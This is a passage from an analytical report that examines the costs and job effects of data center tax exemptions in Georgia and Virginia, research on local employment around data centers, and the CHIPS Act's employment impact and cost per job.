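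That advantage disappears if the but-for share is below about 22 percent, which is within Bartik's range. At 10 percent, the exemption would cause 3,400 jobs, while public spending would support about 9,000. Construction also accounts for 84 percent of the jobs from the exemption, while public spending pays mostly for workers such as teachers, whose jobs don't depend on a continuing building boom.

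Estimates of the cost have been as unstable as estimates of the share. In 2022, Hardee, Hill and Shepherd projected that the exemption would cost the state $50 million in 2025, less than an eighth of the later figure. Virginia's estimates also rose, from $80–100 million a year to $412–685 million once companies had to report their purchases, according to JLARC.

Georgia's cost is still rising quickly. The Governor's Office of Planning and Budget put the savings for data center companies above $1 billion in fiscal 2025 and projected that they would nearly triple by 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). That figure includes local sales taxes and a second exemption, for bulk purchases of computer equipment, while the university's $474 million estimate covers only state tax under the main data center exemption. The $42,600 per job therefore leaves out a large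 part of what Georgia's governments gave up. If the total triples, employment would also have to triple to keep the cost per job from rising.

### Why a state can report a high return and lose money

Justice and Shepherd report a 207 percent return on investment for 2025, but in the same evaluation they conclude that the exemption has a negative effect on the state budget in every year from 2018 to 2030. The same data produce both results because the 207 percent figure compares private income with public money.

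The formula starts with value added, which is roughly the contribution to the state's gross domestic product. It includes wages, profits and some taxes. The exemption caused about $1,329 million of it in 2025, against a net cost to the state of $433 million:

return = (1,329 − 433) ÷ 433 = 2.07, or 207 percent

Georgia collected about 3 cents in taxes on each dollar of value added. At that rate, each dollar of forgone tax revenue would have to generate about $32 of value added for the state to recover it, and the actual figure was less than $3. Most of the value added goes to workers and business owners. Some of the profit may go to shareholders in other states, although it still counts as Georgia's value added.

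A loss to the treasury doesn't necessarily make the exemption a bad policy, since schools don't pay for themselves within a year either. But a legislator who hears "207 percent" could reasonably mistake it for the state's return on its money. A better comparison is with spending the money instead. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the exemption yields $2.86 of value added per dollar from 2018 to 2030, against $1.32 for public services. The second figure measures only the economic activity from the spending, so it excludes the value of what children learn in school.

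These returns are also much lower than the roughly $10.50 of value added per dollar that the researchers reported in their 2022 evaluation. Replacing their 90 percent share with 30 percent would by itself have reduced that figure to $3.50, so most of the reported return came from the assumption they had borrowed from Virginia. Results for single years are unreliable. The 2025 evaluation gives returns ranging from −62 percent for 2022 to 416 percent for 2020, when companies claimed very little.

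The auditors' revised summary of Justice and Shepherd adds some errors. It gives an "economic ROI" of 289 percent. Using the summary's lower estimate of construction activity, value added was about $1,252 million, which is $2.89 per dollar of the $433 million net cost. The full evaluation subtracts the cost before dividing, which would give a return of 189 percent here. The summary also gives a "fiscal ROI" of 4 percent, but the $41.5 million of new revenue is about 9 percent of the $474.2 million cost. Subtracting the cost first, as is conventional, would give a return of about −91 percent.

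Virginia's evaluations are even more sensitive to the assumed share. JLARC reports that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for every dollar of its data center exemption, and that each $1 million supported 84 jobs. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) discusses the same table and notes that only grants produced more jobs per million dollars, and that the data center exemption produced more than four times as many as other tax exemptions.

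That ranking depends on JLARC's decision to use a different but-for share for each kind of incentive. It assumed 10 percent for most grants, citing Bartik and other research, and 100 percent for data centers. It reasoned that the 2019 review had found 90 percent for data centers, and that the exemption had since turned out to be several times more valuable, which would probably be enough to make the difference for the remaining projects. This makes sense if each center was saving more than previously estimated, but not if the exemption's total value rose because there were more centers, since more claimants don't make it more attractive to any one of them.

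With the 10 percent share that JLARC used for grants, the estimate of 84 jobs per million dollars would fall to about 8, well below the 137 for grants and the 20 for other tax exemptions. With Georgia's 30 percent share, it would fall to about 25, or $40,000 per job. Georgia's cost per job on the same basis, before subtracting new tax revenue, was about $47,000. The two states' models therefore differ much less than their published results do, and most of the disagreement is about how many centers would have come without the subsidy.

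The usual reading of the 48 cents, that the state loses 52 cents per forgone dollar, is also inconsistent. It assumes that many of the data centers would have come without the exemption, in which case the exemption can't be credited with all 48 cents. If the exemption really attracted every center, Virginia would have collected no sales tax from them without it, so the state gave up nothing and the 48 cents is a gain. Using JLARC's revenue figures, the state breaks even at a but-for share (the share that came because of the exemption) of about 67 percent.

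Virginia's economic development agency, VEDP, reports a seemingly opposite result. It estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $1.70 in tax revenue over five years for each dollar of the exemption. The results differ mainly because VEDP includes local taxes, which make up about two-thirds of the revenue. State revenue alone comes to 53 cents per dollar, close to JLARC's figure. The exemption may therefore be a poor deal for the state but a very good one for a county that taxes the buildings and servers.

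The $1.70 figure is also based on attributing all of the revenue to the exemption. VEDP separately attributes 90 percent to the exemption when it estimates that Virginia's governments would have been $1.3 billion worse off without it. That estimate subtracts the uncollected sales tax from revenue that already excludes it, so on VEDP's own assumptions the benefit should be larger, at about $4.5 billion. With Georgia's 30 percent share, the exemption would leave state and local governments about $660 million worse off, and it would break even at 38 percent.

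VEDP's calculation relies on company reports that neither the agency nor the tax department independently checked. It leaves out local incentives and counts existing jobs as saved, assuming that a center might close if the state taxed its replacement equipment. Correcting any of these would probably raise the break-even share. Still, in a state with high local taxes on servers, the exemption needs to be decisive much less often than Georgia's does to break even.

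### Whether an exemption is a subsidy

Some critics of this arithmetic reject its premise that states exempting servers give up revenue they should have collected. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that data center exemptions merely extend the ordinary sales tax treatment of business equipment. States almost always exempt manufacturing machinery, and the group attributes the separate treatment of data centers to historical accident. On this view, repealing the exemptions would introduce a harmful distortion.

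Comparing data centers with manufacturers strengthens the case for neutrality made by Cato's Michel. If a state taxes servers at 6 percent but exempts a car factory's robots, a data center pays $6 million in tax on $100 million of servers, while the factory pays nothing on $100 million of robots. Exempting the servers puts the data center on equal terms with the factory.

Calling the exemption normal tax treatment doesn't change its effect on the budget. Without it, Georgia would have about $290 million more a year, if the 30 percent share is right, and about 10,000 fewer jobs, by the model's estimate. The $28,600 per job is the revenue the state would gain from repeal for each job it would lose.

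The argument does change how much that figure should matter. Few people ask how many jobs a state gets for exempting a factory's milling machine, because the usual reason for the exemption is to avoid taxing production. If the same reason applies to servers, the exemption could be good policy even with a but-for share of zero. The test would be whether a tax on servers does more damage than another tax that raises the same amount, which neither the cost per job nor a job forecast measures.

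The claim that these laws only provide ordinary tax treatment is hard to reconcile with their terms. Georgia sets investment and job minimums, can require a bond of up to $20 million, and ends its exemption in 2033. Virginia requires each operator to sign an agreement with its own minimums. A small firm that buys one rack of servers for its office doesn't qualify under these provisions, although the case against taxing business equipment applies equally to it.

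A state that accepted the National Taxpayers Union's principle could exempt servers for firms of every size and drop the job requirements. It would then not need a job forecast to defend the exemption. But if a state makes jobs a condition of the tax break and cites them as its purpose, it is reasonable to ask how many jobs the tax break caused and what each one cost.

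## What data centers have delivered

Economists can check job forecasts by comparing employment records from places where data centers opened with those from places where none did. Their estimates range from no detectable gain to several thousand jobs in a typical county. Much of the disagreement comes from which places they compare, because data centers tend to open where the economy is already growing.

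### Places that almost got a data center

The most convincing estimate so far comes from the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who summarized their research for Brookings. They linked records of about 1,500 American data centers, and of 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled, to county employment and wage data for 2003 to 2024. They then compared labor markets where a data center opened with those where the company pulled out.

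Ordinary counties are a poor comparison for those that get large data centers, which were already growing faster. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), an earlier version of Bahar and Wright's research, reports that private employment grew 13.6 percent from 2003 to 2007 in counties that later got a large data center, against 7.8 percent elsewhere. Those counties would probably have kept outgrowing the rest without a data center. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other counties, data centers appeared to raise total private employment by 15 percent, more than three times the estimate from Bahar and Wright's preferred method.

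A county where a data center project was canceled is a useful comparison for counties that got one, because a company had chosen it too. The company had probably checked the power supply, fiber connections and land, so the county resembles those with data centers in ways that most counties don't. Economists have compared winning and runner-up sites for large factories for the same reason.

The comparison could still be wrong in either direction. If a company cancels because the utility can't supply enough power, the same shortage may hold back other local employers, and the method would then overstate what data centers add elsewhere. If prosperous residents block a project, their county may grow quickly anyway, and the method would then understate the gain. The sample is also small, at 52 projects, and Brookings notes that the estimates for single years are noisier than the average for the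 whole period.

Over the first decade after a large data center opened, employment rose 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, relative to the comparison places. These gains come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. The percentages are large because these industries start small. A county with 200 data processing workers needs only 112 more for a 56 percent increase. Wages didn't change, but home prices rose 2 to 5 percent, which benefits owners and hurts people who want to buy.

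The 100 to 200 jobs probably leave out many of the guards and electricians at the site, since their employers usually belong to other industries. They also leave out jobs at restaurants and shops. But a typical county may have more than one center, as about half the counties in the earlier sample had at least two large ones. By JLARC's figures for Virginia, two typical buildings would together have about 50 employees and 50 contractors. The estimate could therefore include some hiring at nearby technology and telecom firms, but it is too small to indicate a new technology hub.

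### What changed when the sample grew

Bahar and Wright's earlier results were much more favorable to data centers. Bahar and Wright used a synthetic control, which compares each county that got a data center with a weighted blend of counties that didn't. The weights make the blend's employment follow the same path as the real county's before the data center opens. If the real county later has 104,000 jobs and the blend has 100,000, the estimated effect is 4 percent.

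The table compares the earlier estimates, which are for six years after the opening, with the revised ones, which are for the first decade. The earlier figures for data processing and telecommunications come from a follow-up note, Bahar and Wright's *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026).

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | About 770 | About 1,500 |
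| Comparison | Blends of counties without a large center | Places with a canceled project |
| Data processing jobs | +64% | +56% |
| Telecommunications jobs | +40% | +43% |
| Total private employment | +4–5% | No figure in the summary's text |
| Wages | About +3% | No change |
| Home prices | +2%, not statistically significant | +2–5% |
| Jobs in a typical county | 4,400 across all industries | 100–200 |

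The results for the industries closest to data centers hardly changed, but the wage gain and the claim of a broad rise in employment disappeared. Comparing the earlier figure of 4,400 jobs with the later 100–200 exaggerates the drop, because the earlier figure covers the whole private sector. A closer match is the earlier estimate of about 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes data processing, telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting. Compared with that estimate, the gain still shrank by more than half.

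Both the sample and the comparison group changed, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but the comparison group probably did. A blend of counties can match another county's past employment without sharing whatever made a company expect that county to grow, whereas a canceled project is direct evidence that a company wanted to build there.

In the earlier paper, Bahar and Wright also assigned false opening dates to 300 counties that had no large data center and repeated the calculation. After six years, 63 percent of those counties showed a gap, positive or negative, at least as large as the real average. They called this test inconclusive, which is fair, since a single county's employment varies much more than an average over 90 counties. But the result means that it isn't unusual for a county with a data center to have 4 percent more jobs than its blend.

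The earlier numbers still circulate. In an excerpt for the trade magazine *Site Selection*, Bahar and Wright report the 4–5 percent rise in total employment and the 3–4 percent rise in wages, although they call the information-sector result "the least settled of our findings". A county official who relied on the excerpt would expect far more from a data center than the revised research supports.

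### Hyperscale and colocation centers

In the revised results, hyperscale and colocation data centers both bring data processing jobs, but only hyperscale centers bring telecom jobs. Brookings's explanation, which is plausible, is that a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fiber and people to run the network, while a colocation center's tenants may have all their staff in another city.

The follow-up note from May weakens this explanation. It found that telecom employment rose by similar amounts in both kinds of county, 46 percent with hyperscale centers and 36 percent with colocation. Most of the hyperscale advantage came from "other information services", a category that then included internet publishing and web search. Bahar and Wright have consistently found that hyperscale counties gain more, but they have not settled which employers account for the difference.

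Hyperscale counties are also much smaller than colocation counties. In the earlier sample, the median hyperscale county had 36,000 private jobs and the median colocation county 366,000. A 43 percent rise in information-sector employment in the median hyperscale county therefore came to only about 290 jobs. The gap between the two types remained when Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size, so a small starting point doesn't fully explain it.

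Bahar and Wright also used an archive of online job advertisements to look for clusters of firms around individual hyperscale centers. After a center opened, advertisements from other data processing firms within five kilometers rose 184 percent relative to the area 25 to 50 kilometers away. They interpret this as firms moving close to the computing they use. However, the result comes from only 17 centers, and the firms include colocation companies that want the same power and fiber for their own buildings. Bahar and Wright tested seven groups of employers at three distances, and some of the results were negative. Web search and information firms, for example, advertised 41 percent less at five to ten kilometers.

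Brookings reports that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties and 62 percent in colocation counties. If so, the incentives are largest, relative to investment, at the centers that bring the fewest jobs. The 62 percent figure is rough because the earlier paper divided each state's total subsidy among counties, without records of what each center received.

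### Larger gains in cities

Two 2026 *Fortune* articles reported wider gains. One emphasized the divide between cities and rural areas, and the other emphasized that the gains were small and uneven. Both draw on the same study, by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech, so they aren't separate evidence.

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) describes a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that got a data center with the change in similar places that didn't. If employment grows 10 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the data center.

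Yue and Zeng found that in the first three years after a county's first data center opened, employment rose by 0.9 percent more than in similar counties. Over a longer period, the gap grew to about 3.5 percent for employment, 5 percent for wages and 4.7 percent for the number of businesses. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) presents the study as showing a short-term boost with less measurable long-term benefits, but the gains Yue and Zeng found grew over time.

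Nearly all the gains were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose 4.1 percent. In less populous counties, the effects on jobs and wages were negligible. According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, unemployment fell slightly in non-metropolitan counties, but employment did not measurably rise. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to cities already having the contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers that a data center hires, while a rural center brings many of them in from outside the county.

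This is probably part of the explanation. But 3.5 percent is a lot of jobs to attribute to data centers. In a county with 100,000 jobs, it is 3,500. Even if the county eventually had five centers with 100 permanent workers each, each of those 500 jobs would have to account for seven jobs in total, including itself. That is more than the multiplier of 5.5 in PwC's forecast for the industry. Continuing construction could account for some of the difference. Companies may also have chosen metropolitan counties that were about to grow faster than their neighbors, and the method may attribute some of that growth to data centers.

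Yue and Zeng's rural result is a better guide to a truly remote county than Bahar and Wright's earlier paper, which seems to contradict it. The earlier paper reported a larger employment gain in "rural" counties (5.6 percent) than in "urban" ones (3.3 percent), but it defined "rural" as the smaller half of the counties that got a data center. The median county in that sample had around 100,000 private jobs, so many of the "rural" ones may have been small metropolitan areas.

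### Predicting where data centers would go

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, object that a difference-in-differences design can't fully separate the effect of data centers from the reasons companies chose the site. They used a shift-share instrument instead. It predicts each county's data center growth from circumstances that existed long before the boom:

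predicted growth = the county's historical exposure × the growth of data centers abroad

Their first version measured a county's exposure in two ways, by how close it lay to an old long-distance fiber connection and by its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. The economists then estimated the effect on jobs using only the predicted part of data center growth. A county's own recent boom can't have caused data centers to multiply in China, so this method removes one source of bias.

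From 1995 to 2020, a 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue was associated with about 3.9 percent more total employment and 29 percent more data processing employment. In comparisons limited to counties in the same state, the effect on total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The effect on construction almost vanished, but data processing employment still rose by about 25 percent.

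The estimate for total employment has a more serious problem. As a check, the economists estimated the effect of having any data center at all, and the result implies about 19 percent more jobs, which is more than server technicians and their suppliers could plausibly account for. Cities with many educated people have added jobs in software, finance and medicine since 1995, and the 1980 college share would predict both those jobs and data centers.

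In the revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the instrument with one that measures exposure by where the terrain made long-distance fiber routes cheap and where a building could connect to the fiber. The new instrument is an improvement because it doesn't systematically predict how counties fared before data centers spread, and the effects on total and construction employment are still positive. Some doubt remains because fiber often followed railroads and other transportation corridors, which may also have attracted warehouses while data centers were spreading.

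### No detectable gain in Texas

The least favorable result comes from Texas. *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by the economist Michael Hicks, compares quarterly employment in Texas counties before and after data centers opened, using opening dates from the state's register of tax exemptions. Hicks found no statistically significant job gain in the information sector. He found about 195 additional jobs in commercial building construction for each opening, but no clear increase in construction employment overall. He concludes that the net effect on employment is zero and that states can't justify the incentives as job creation.

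His evidence does not show that the effect was zero. His estimate for data processing was 153 jobs per opening, very close to what Bahar and Wright found for a typical county, but the Texas data were too variable to distinguish 153 from zero. A gain of that size would be even harder to detect in the information sector of a county like Dallas, where employment can change by more than that in a quarter for unrelated reasons.

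Hicks argues that losses elsewhere in the information sector cancel out new data center jobs. He notes that since 2010 the country has gained 256,000 jobs in data processing and lost 294,000 in wired telecommunications, and that many of these may be the same people under a new industry code. This is a good reason to distrust national growth figures for the industry. It is a weaker explanation for the Texas result, because a nationwide change in codes affects counties with and without data centers, so comparing them should remove most of its effect.

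The studies agree more about data processing jobs than about total employment. The estimated effect on data processing is usually positive and, where researchers give a number, amounts to one or two hundred jobs. The estimated effect on total employment depends on which counties they compare, and Bahar and Wright's most favorable estimate did not hold up when they revised their paper.

### A national construction boom

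Construction has had a much more visible effect nationally. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, *Fortune*, 2026). *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (International Business Times UK, 2026) dates the increase from 2022. The bank's estimate in early June was 212,000, according to *高盛AI报告* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网, so the figure rose by half in about six months. The site cautions that employment may fall when the projects are finished.

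The data center boom adds less to GDP than companies spend on it, because GDP measures domestic production. If a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract the same $100 million as imports.

A construction boom this large can still produce only small permanent gains in each county. Suppose each building takes 18 months and an average of 1,000 workers to build, then employs 50 permanent staff, the number JLARC gives as typical. The industry's 319,000 construction workers could then have 319 buildings under way at once, which would employ about 16,000 people when they open. Spread over 150 counties, each would get roughly two buildings and 100 permanent jobs.

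To keep all 319,000 construction workers employed, companies would have to start another 319 buildings as the current ones finish. Construction employment depends on how much the industry is building at the time, so if companies stopped starting new projects, most of the construction jobs would be gone within two years. The 16,000 permanent jobs at the completed buildings would remain.

A county's construction boom can outlast a single project. Bahar and Wright found in an earlier paper that construction employment was still 11 percent higher six years after the first opening, probably because companies build campuses in phases and other firms follow. The original estimates by Alvarez and colleagues were largest in the early years and much smaller by 2020. However long the boom lasts, many of the workers may commute from elsewhere or move on to the next site, so a county can host thousands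 of construction jobs but have few residents working in them.

### The largest campuses are too new to measure

Most of this evidence predates the largest AI campuses. The first version of Alvarez and colleagues' study covers years only through 2020, and the employment data in the Brookings and Texas research end in 2024. Data ending in 2024 can show ten years of operation only for centers that opened by 2014, when companies were building for websites and cloud storage.

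Larger campuses should employ more people, especially during construction, but the research gives little guidance on how many more. In Bahar and Wright's earlier version, counties whose first center opened between 2015 and 2019 had larger employment gains than those that started earlier, perhaps because the buildings were bigger. Hicks found the opposite in Texas and suggests that companies may have learned to install equipment with fewer workers.

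Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) used an industry database and found that 67 percent of planned centers are in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of those now operating. The planned centers include those under construction and those on land that developers hold for later, and some will never open. A site that is rural by the Census Bureau's definition can also be on the edge of a metropolitan county, within reach of a city's contractors and suppliers. For sites farther out, the closest evidence is Yue and Zeng's estimate for non-metropolitan counties, where employment didn't measurably rise.

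## What chip fabs have delivered

The chip industry forecast that a federal program like the CHIPS Act of 2022 would create 280,000 permanent jobs. According to the most careful study so far, the act created between 30,000 and 47,000 jobs, many of them in construction. Most of the gain in chip employment had disappeared by early 2025. But fabs take years to build, and some of the largest that the act funded haven't opened yet.

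### What the industry and the government promised

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, published a forecast with the consultancy Oxford Economics in May 2021. They predicted that a $50 billion federal program would add 280,000 permanent jobs to the economy after 2026, including 42,000 in the chip industry, according to I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States*. That is a multiplier of 6.7, excluding temporary jobs building the fabs, compared with PwC's 5.5 for data centers, which includes construction. Fabs buy a lot from specialized suppliers, but the forecast still depends on 238,000 jobs appearing outside the chip industry.

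By 2025 the association was projecting a larger number than before. It said more than half a trillion dollars of announced private investment would "create and support" over 500,000 jobs, as reported in EMSNow's *SIA 2025 State of the Industry Report* (2025). The technology policy think tank ITIF then described the 500,000 as jobs that already existed because of the act and other incentives, including 70,000 in chip research, design and fabrication. Federal statistics show only about 190,000 people in chip manufacturing in early 2025, roughly 5,000 more than before the boom. Some chip designers are counted in other industry categories, but hiring there would have had to be extraordinary for the total to reach 70,000.

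The Department of Commerce also put job figures in its award announcements. In April 2024 it said that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, would create about 6,000 permanent jobs and more than 20,000 construction jobs in Arizona. The construction figure is a running total of workers, like Oracle's count at Abilene. In another document, Commerce estimated that one company's projects would create more than 14,000 jobs over two decades, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office. GAO found that Commerce considered job creation when it chose the larger projects but gave the most weight to economic and national security.

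### Comparing counties

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025; final version June 2026) measures changes in employment. It uses quarterly employment data by county and industry, drawn from unemployment insurance records, from 2015 to early 2025.

The first difference-in-differences comparison is between 149 counties that already had some kind of chip facility in 2021 and 752 counties that had at least 100 high-tech workers but no chip facility. The second is between the 83 of those 149 counties that had a fab and the other 66, where chip companies did other work, such as design. Most of the act's money was for fabs, so the counties with fabs should have gained more.

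In their preferred estimates, Erten and colleagues weighted the comparison counties so that employment there followed the same trend as in the chip counties before June 2021. This produced the following gains per county:

| Average gain in jobs | 149 chip counties | 83 fab counties |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 110 | 180 |
| Chipmaking equipment and materials | 16 | 27 |
| Other suppliers | 54 | −48 |
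| Nonresidential construction | 136 | 203 |
| Total | 316 | 362 |

The gain in chip production is about 12 percent in both comparisons. To get national totals, they multiplied by the number of counties:

- **Chip counties:** 149 × 110 = 16,390 chip jobs, and 149 × 206 = 30,694 related jobs, for a total of 47,084.
- **Fab counties:** 83 × 180 = 14,940 chip jobs, and 83 × 182 = 15,106 related jobs, for a total of 30,046.

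These are two estimates of the same national effect, so they shouldn't be added together. Erten and colleagues round the range to 30,000–45,000 jobs. *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 30,000–46,000.

The multiplication makes the results look more precise than they are. The 95 percent confidence interval for chip jobs nationally runs from about 6,000 to 27,000 in the first comparison and from about 6,000 to 23,000 in the second. The two estimates for other suppliers have opposite signs, so they are weak evidence on whether suppliers gained. The construction result is clearer, but construction jobs are temporary, and they make up 43 percent of the total in the first comparison and 56 percent in the second.

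Multiplying also assumes that the chip counties didn't take their new workers from the comparison counties. That assumption is reasonable for chip production, because the comparison counties had very few chip workers to lose. National employment in the industry also rose by a similar amount, from about 185,000 before the boom to about 203,000 after it. The assumption is weaker for construction, since almost every county has builders who could take a job at a nearby fab.

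The estimates are probably too low, for two reasons. The study misses any new fab in a county that had no chip facility in 2021. The government also withholds county figures that might reveal an individual company's employment, and Erten and colleagues entered zero for those. In May 2021, the missing figures covered more than 46,000 workers, a quarter of the industry.

The study found no reliable effect on total employment. Chip counties lost about 2,200 jobs relative to the first comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They gained about 8,500 relative to the second, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. That gain is more likely to reflect differences in how large urban counties and smaller ones recovered from the pandemic than an effect of the act, which would have had to create 46 other jobs for each new chip job.

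### Companies hired before the act passed

Nearly all of the increase in chip employment came between June 2021 and August 2022, when President Biden signed the act. Commerce didn't announce its first final award until September 2024. If the act caused the hiring, companies must have hired in expectation of the money.

Chipmakers had good reason to expect the subsidies after the Senate passed a precursor bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. Investors seem to have expected them even earlier. In the three days around the bill's introduction in May, chipmakers' share prices rose about 2.7 percent more than expected from the wider market's movement. The prices hardly reacted when the final act passed.

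Companies could also add workers quickly at fabs they already had. In July 2021 GlobalFoundries said it would expand its fab in Malta, New York, and add about 1,000 employees. Other companies may have hired staff to plan new fabs, or hired engineers early because they expected a shortage once the subsidies arrived.

The global chip shortage is the obvious alternative explanation, since it gave companies a reason to expand with or without a subsidy. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already severe in late 2020, five or six months before hiring jumped. They add that Canada's small chip industry had no similar jump in employment.

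Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, a Harvard economist whose comment the journal published with the study, finds this unconvincing. He looked at Germany, whose chip industry is several times larger than Canada's, and removed the jumps in the employment data that occur when statisticians move companies between industries. German employment followed much the same path as American employment after this adjustment. It was flat before 2021, rose from spring 2021 through 2022, and fell in 2024. The CHIPS Act can't explain hiring in Germany, although removing the jumps may not be correct.

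He also objects to the comparison groups. The comparison counties together never had more than 3,000 chip workers, so they can't show how chip employment would have changed without the act. In effect, the study measures the average change in the chip counties from before to after June 2021. Dividing the national increase of 18,000 jobs by 149 counties gives about 121 jobs per county, close to the study's 110, without using any comparison county.

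Chodorow-Reich then did his own comparison with other high-tech industries across the country and confirmed that chip employment grew unusually fast from May 2021. So the disagreement is mainly about the cause. He suggests that both causes may have been necessary, because the shortage meant that companies had to expand somewhere and the prospect of a subsidy led them to do it in the United States. This explanation fits the evidence best, and it implies that the same subsidy might produce much less hiring when demand for chips is weak.

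In the discussion that followed, Bilge Erten described a more useful test, in which the team compared chip counties whose companies later won awards with those whose companies didn't. Employment still rose more in the counties with winning companies, though by less than in the main results. Both groups faced the same shortage, so this is some evidence that the subsidy mattered, but it isn't conclusive because Commerce may have chosen companies that were already growing.

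Some of the gain may also have come from keeping jobs instead of adding them. The economist John Haltiwanger said a first look at other federal data showed that the rise in employment coincided with fewer plant closures and fewer job cuts at plants that stayed open. He wondered whether the act was supporting businesses that would otherwise have failed.

### Most of the gain disappeared

American chip employment stayed near its peak for about two years, then dropped sharply from mid-2024. The NBER summary shows it at around 190,000 in early 2025, which would leave about 5,000 of the 18,000 additional jobs. Pinelopi Goldberg, a Yale economist who wrote the journal's other comment, calls the gains "almost entirely reversed".

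The estimate of 15,000 to 16,000 jobs is an average from mid-2021 to early 2025, and most of those quarters came before the drop. It does not measure how many additional people still had chip jobs at the end of the study.

Intel, which announced 15,000 job cuts worldwide in August 2024 because of its own business troubles, probably accounts for a large part of the decline. Joseph Stiglitz suggested that companies also cut jobs because they began to doubt that the subsidies would survive. The drop began at about the time Biden left the presidential race, and if companies had hired in expectation of awards, they could also dismiss people when the awards looked less certain. But German employment also fell that year, which suggests that weak demand was at least partly responsible. US employment fell just as Commerce was completing most of its awards.

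Goldberg also asks who benefited from the jobs while they lasted. The fab counties were already larger, more urban and better paid than the comparison counties, although the Biden administration sometimes presented its industrial policy as help for places that had fallen behind. She also wants to know where the new workers came from, since some may have left other high-tech employers in the same county.

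### Whether wages rose

Published summaries differ on wages because they describe different versions of the study. The September conference draft of Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) reported that average weekly pay in the industry rose by $206 to $232 in affected counties. Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025), which summarizes that draft, still says the act increased wages. The NBER summary of a later version says the study found no evidence of an effect on wages.

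The final version's preferred estimate is that wages rose by $166 a week, or 15 percent, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or negative. Erten and colleagues call the evidence "no stronger than suggestive".

The comparison with other high-tech counties shows a statistically significant rise of $223, but few of those counties have chip workers whose pay could serve as a benchmark. The wage estimates also use exactly as many observations as the employment estimates, which suggests that counties with no published chip employment have a wage of zero in the data. If so, a county's wages would appear to jump whenever its figures became public. Even a real increase in average pay might only mean that companies hired more engineers and fewer operators.

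### The cost of a job

The cost per job depends on whether you count all $52.7 billion that Congress appropriated or only what the government has paid out. By April 2026, Commerce had paid chip companies $13.1 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

| Money counted | Per chip job (15,000–16,000) | Per job of any kind (30,000–46,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $52.7 billion appropriated | $3.3–3.5 million | $1.1–1.8 million |
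| $13.1 billion paid out | $820,000–870,000 | $285,000–437,000 |

The first row overstates the act's cost per job because it divides the cost of fabs that may open in 2030 by jobs that existed before early 2025. The cost also includes $11 billion for research, although Commerce has since canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion.

The second row looks more realistic but also has a timing problem, because companies did most of the hiring before August 2022, when they hadn't yet received any of the money. Intel received $7.9 billion of the $13.1 billion, including $5.7 billion for which the government got shares in return. Neither row includes the investment tax credit.

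Companies also pay for most of each fab themselves. The median award covers 14.2 percent of a project's planned capital spending, according to GAO. At that rate, a $1 billion fab with 300 employees would get $142 million, or about $473,000 per job, while the total investment would be $3.3 million per job. The grant's cost to taxpayers per job created is $473,000 only if the company wouldn't have built the fab without it. Commerce tried to account for this by estimating how much each company needed, beyond the tax credit and state subsidies, to make its project worthwhile.

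A larger objection is that dividing the program's whole cost by the number of jobs gives no value to a secure supply of chips. The Commerce Department expects the funded projects to raise the American share of production of the most advanced logic chips, which process data, from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. If a war cut off supplies from Taiwan, that capacity could be worth far more than the wages paid at the American plants.

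Erten and colleagues suggest treating new jobs as a reduction in the net cost of security, because the people in them pay more tax and need fewer benefits. This is sensible in a recession, but the savings were probably small in 2021 and 2022. Employers had more vacancies than they could fill, so many of the new chip workers would probably have had jobs elsewhere. Chodorow-Reich argues that no spending program could have raised total employment much in those conditions, since the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to cool the labor market.

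### The largest projects

The study ends too early to include most of the permanent jobs at new fabs. Progress at five of the largest projects varied widely by mid-2026. The awards and most of the dates below come from GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Project | Federal grants and loans | Earlier date for opening or production | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | $2.9 billion | 2024 | Completed in 2025 |
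| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | $6.4 billion | 2026 | 2027 |
| Intel, Ohio | $1.5 billion | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York, first fab | $2.9 billion | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas, first fab | $2.25 billion | 2024 | 2026 |

TSMC is furthest along. The Commerce Department certified its first Arizona fab as complete in June 2025, though TSMC had started building it before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. TSMC delayed its second fab from 2026 to 2028, then moved it up to 2027 because customers wanted more AI chips.

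When Intel announced its Ohio project in 2022, it promised 3,000 permanent jobs. In 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030, citing business needs and market demand, and said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. Construction was still under way in June 2026.

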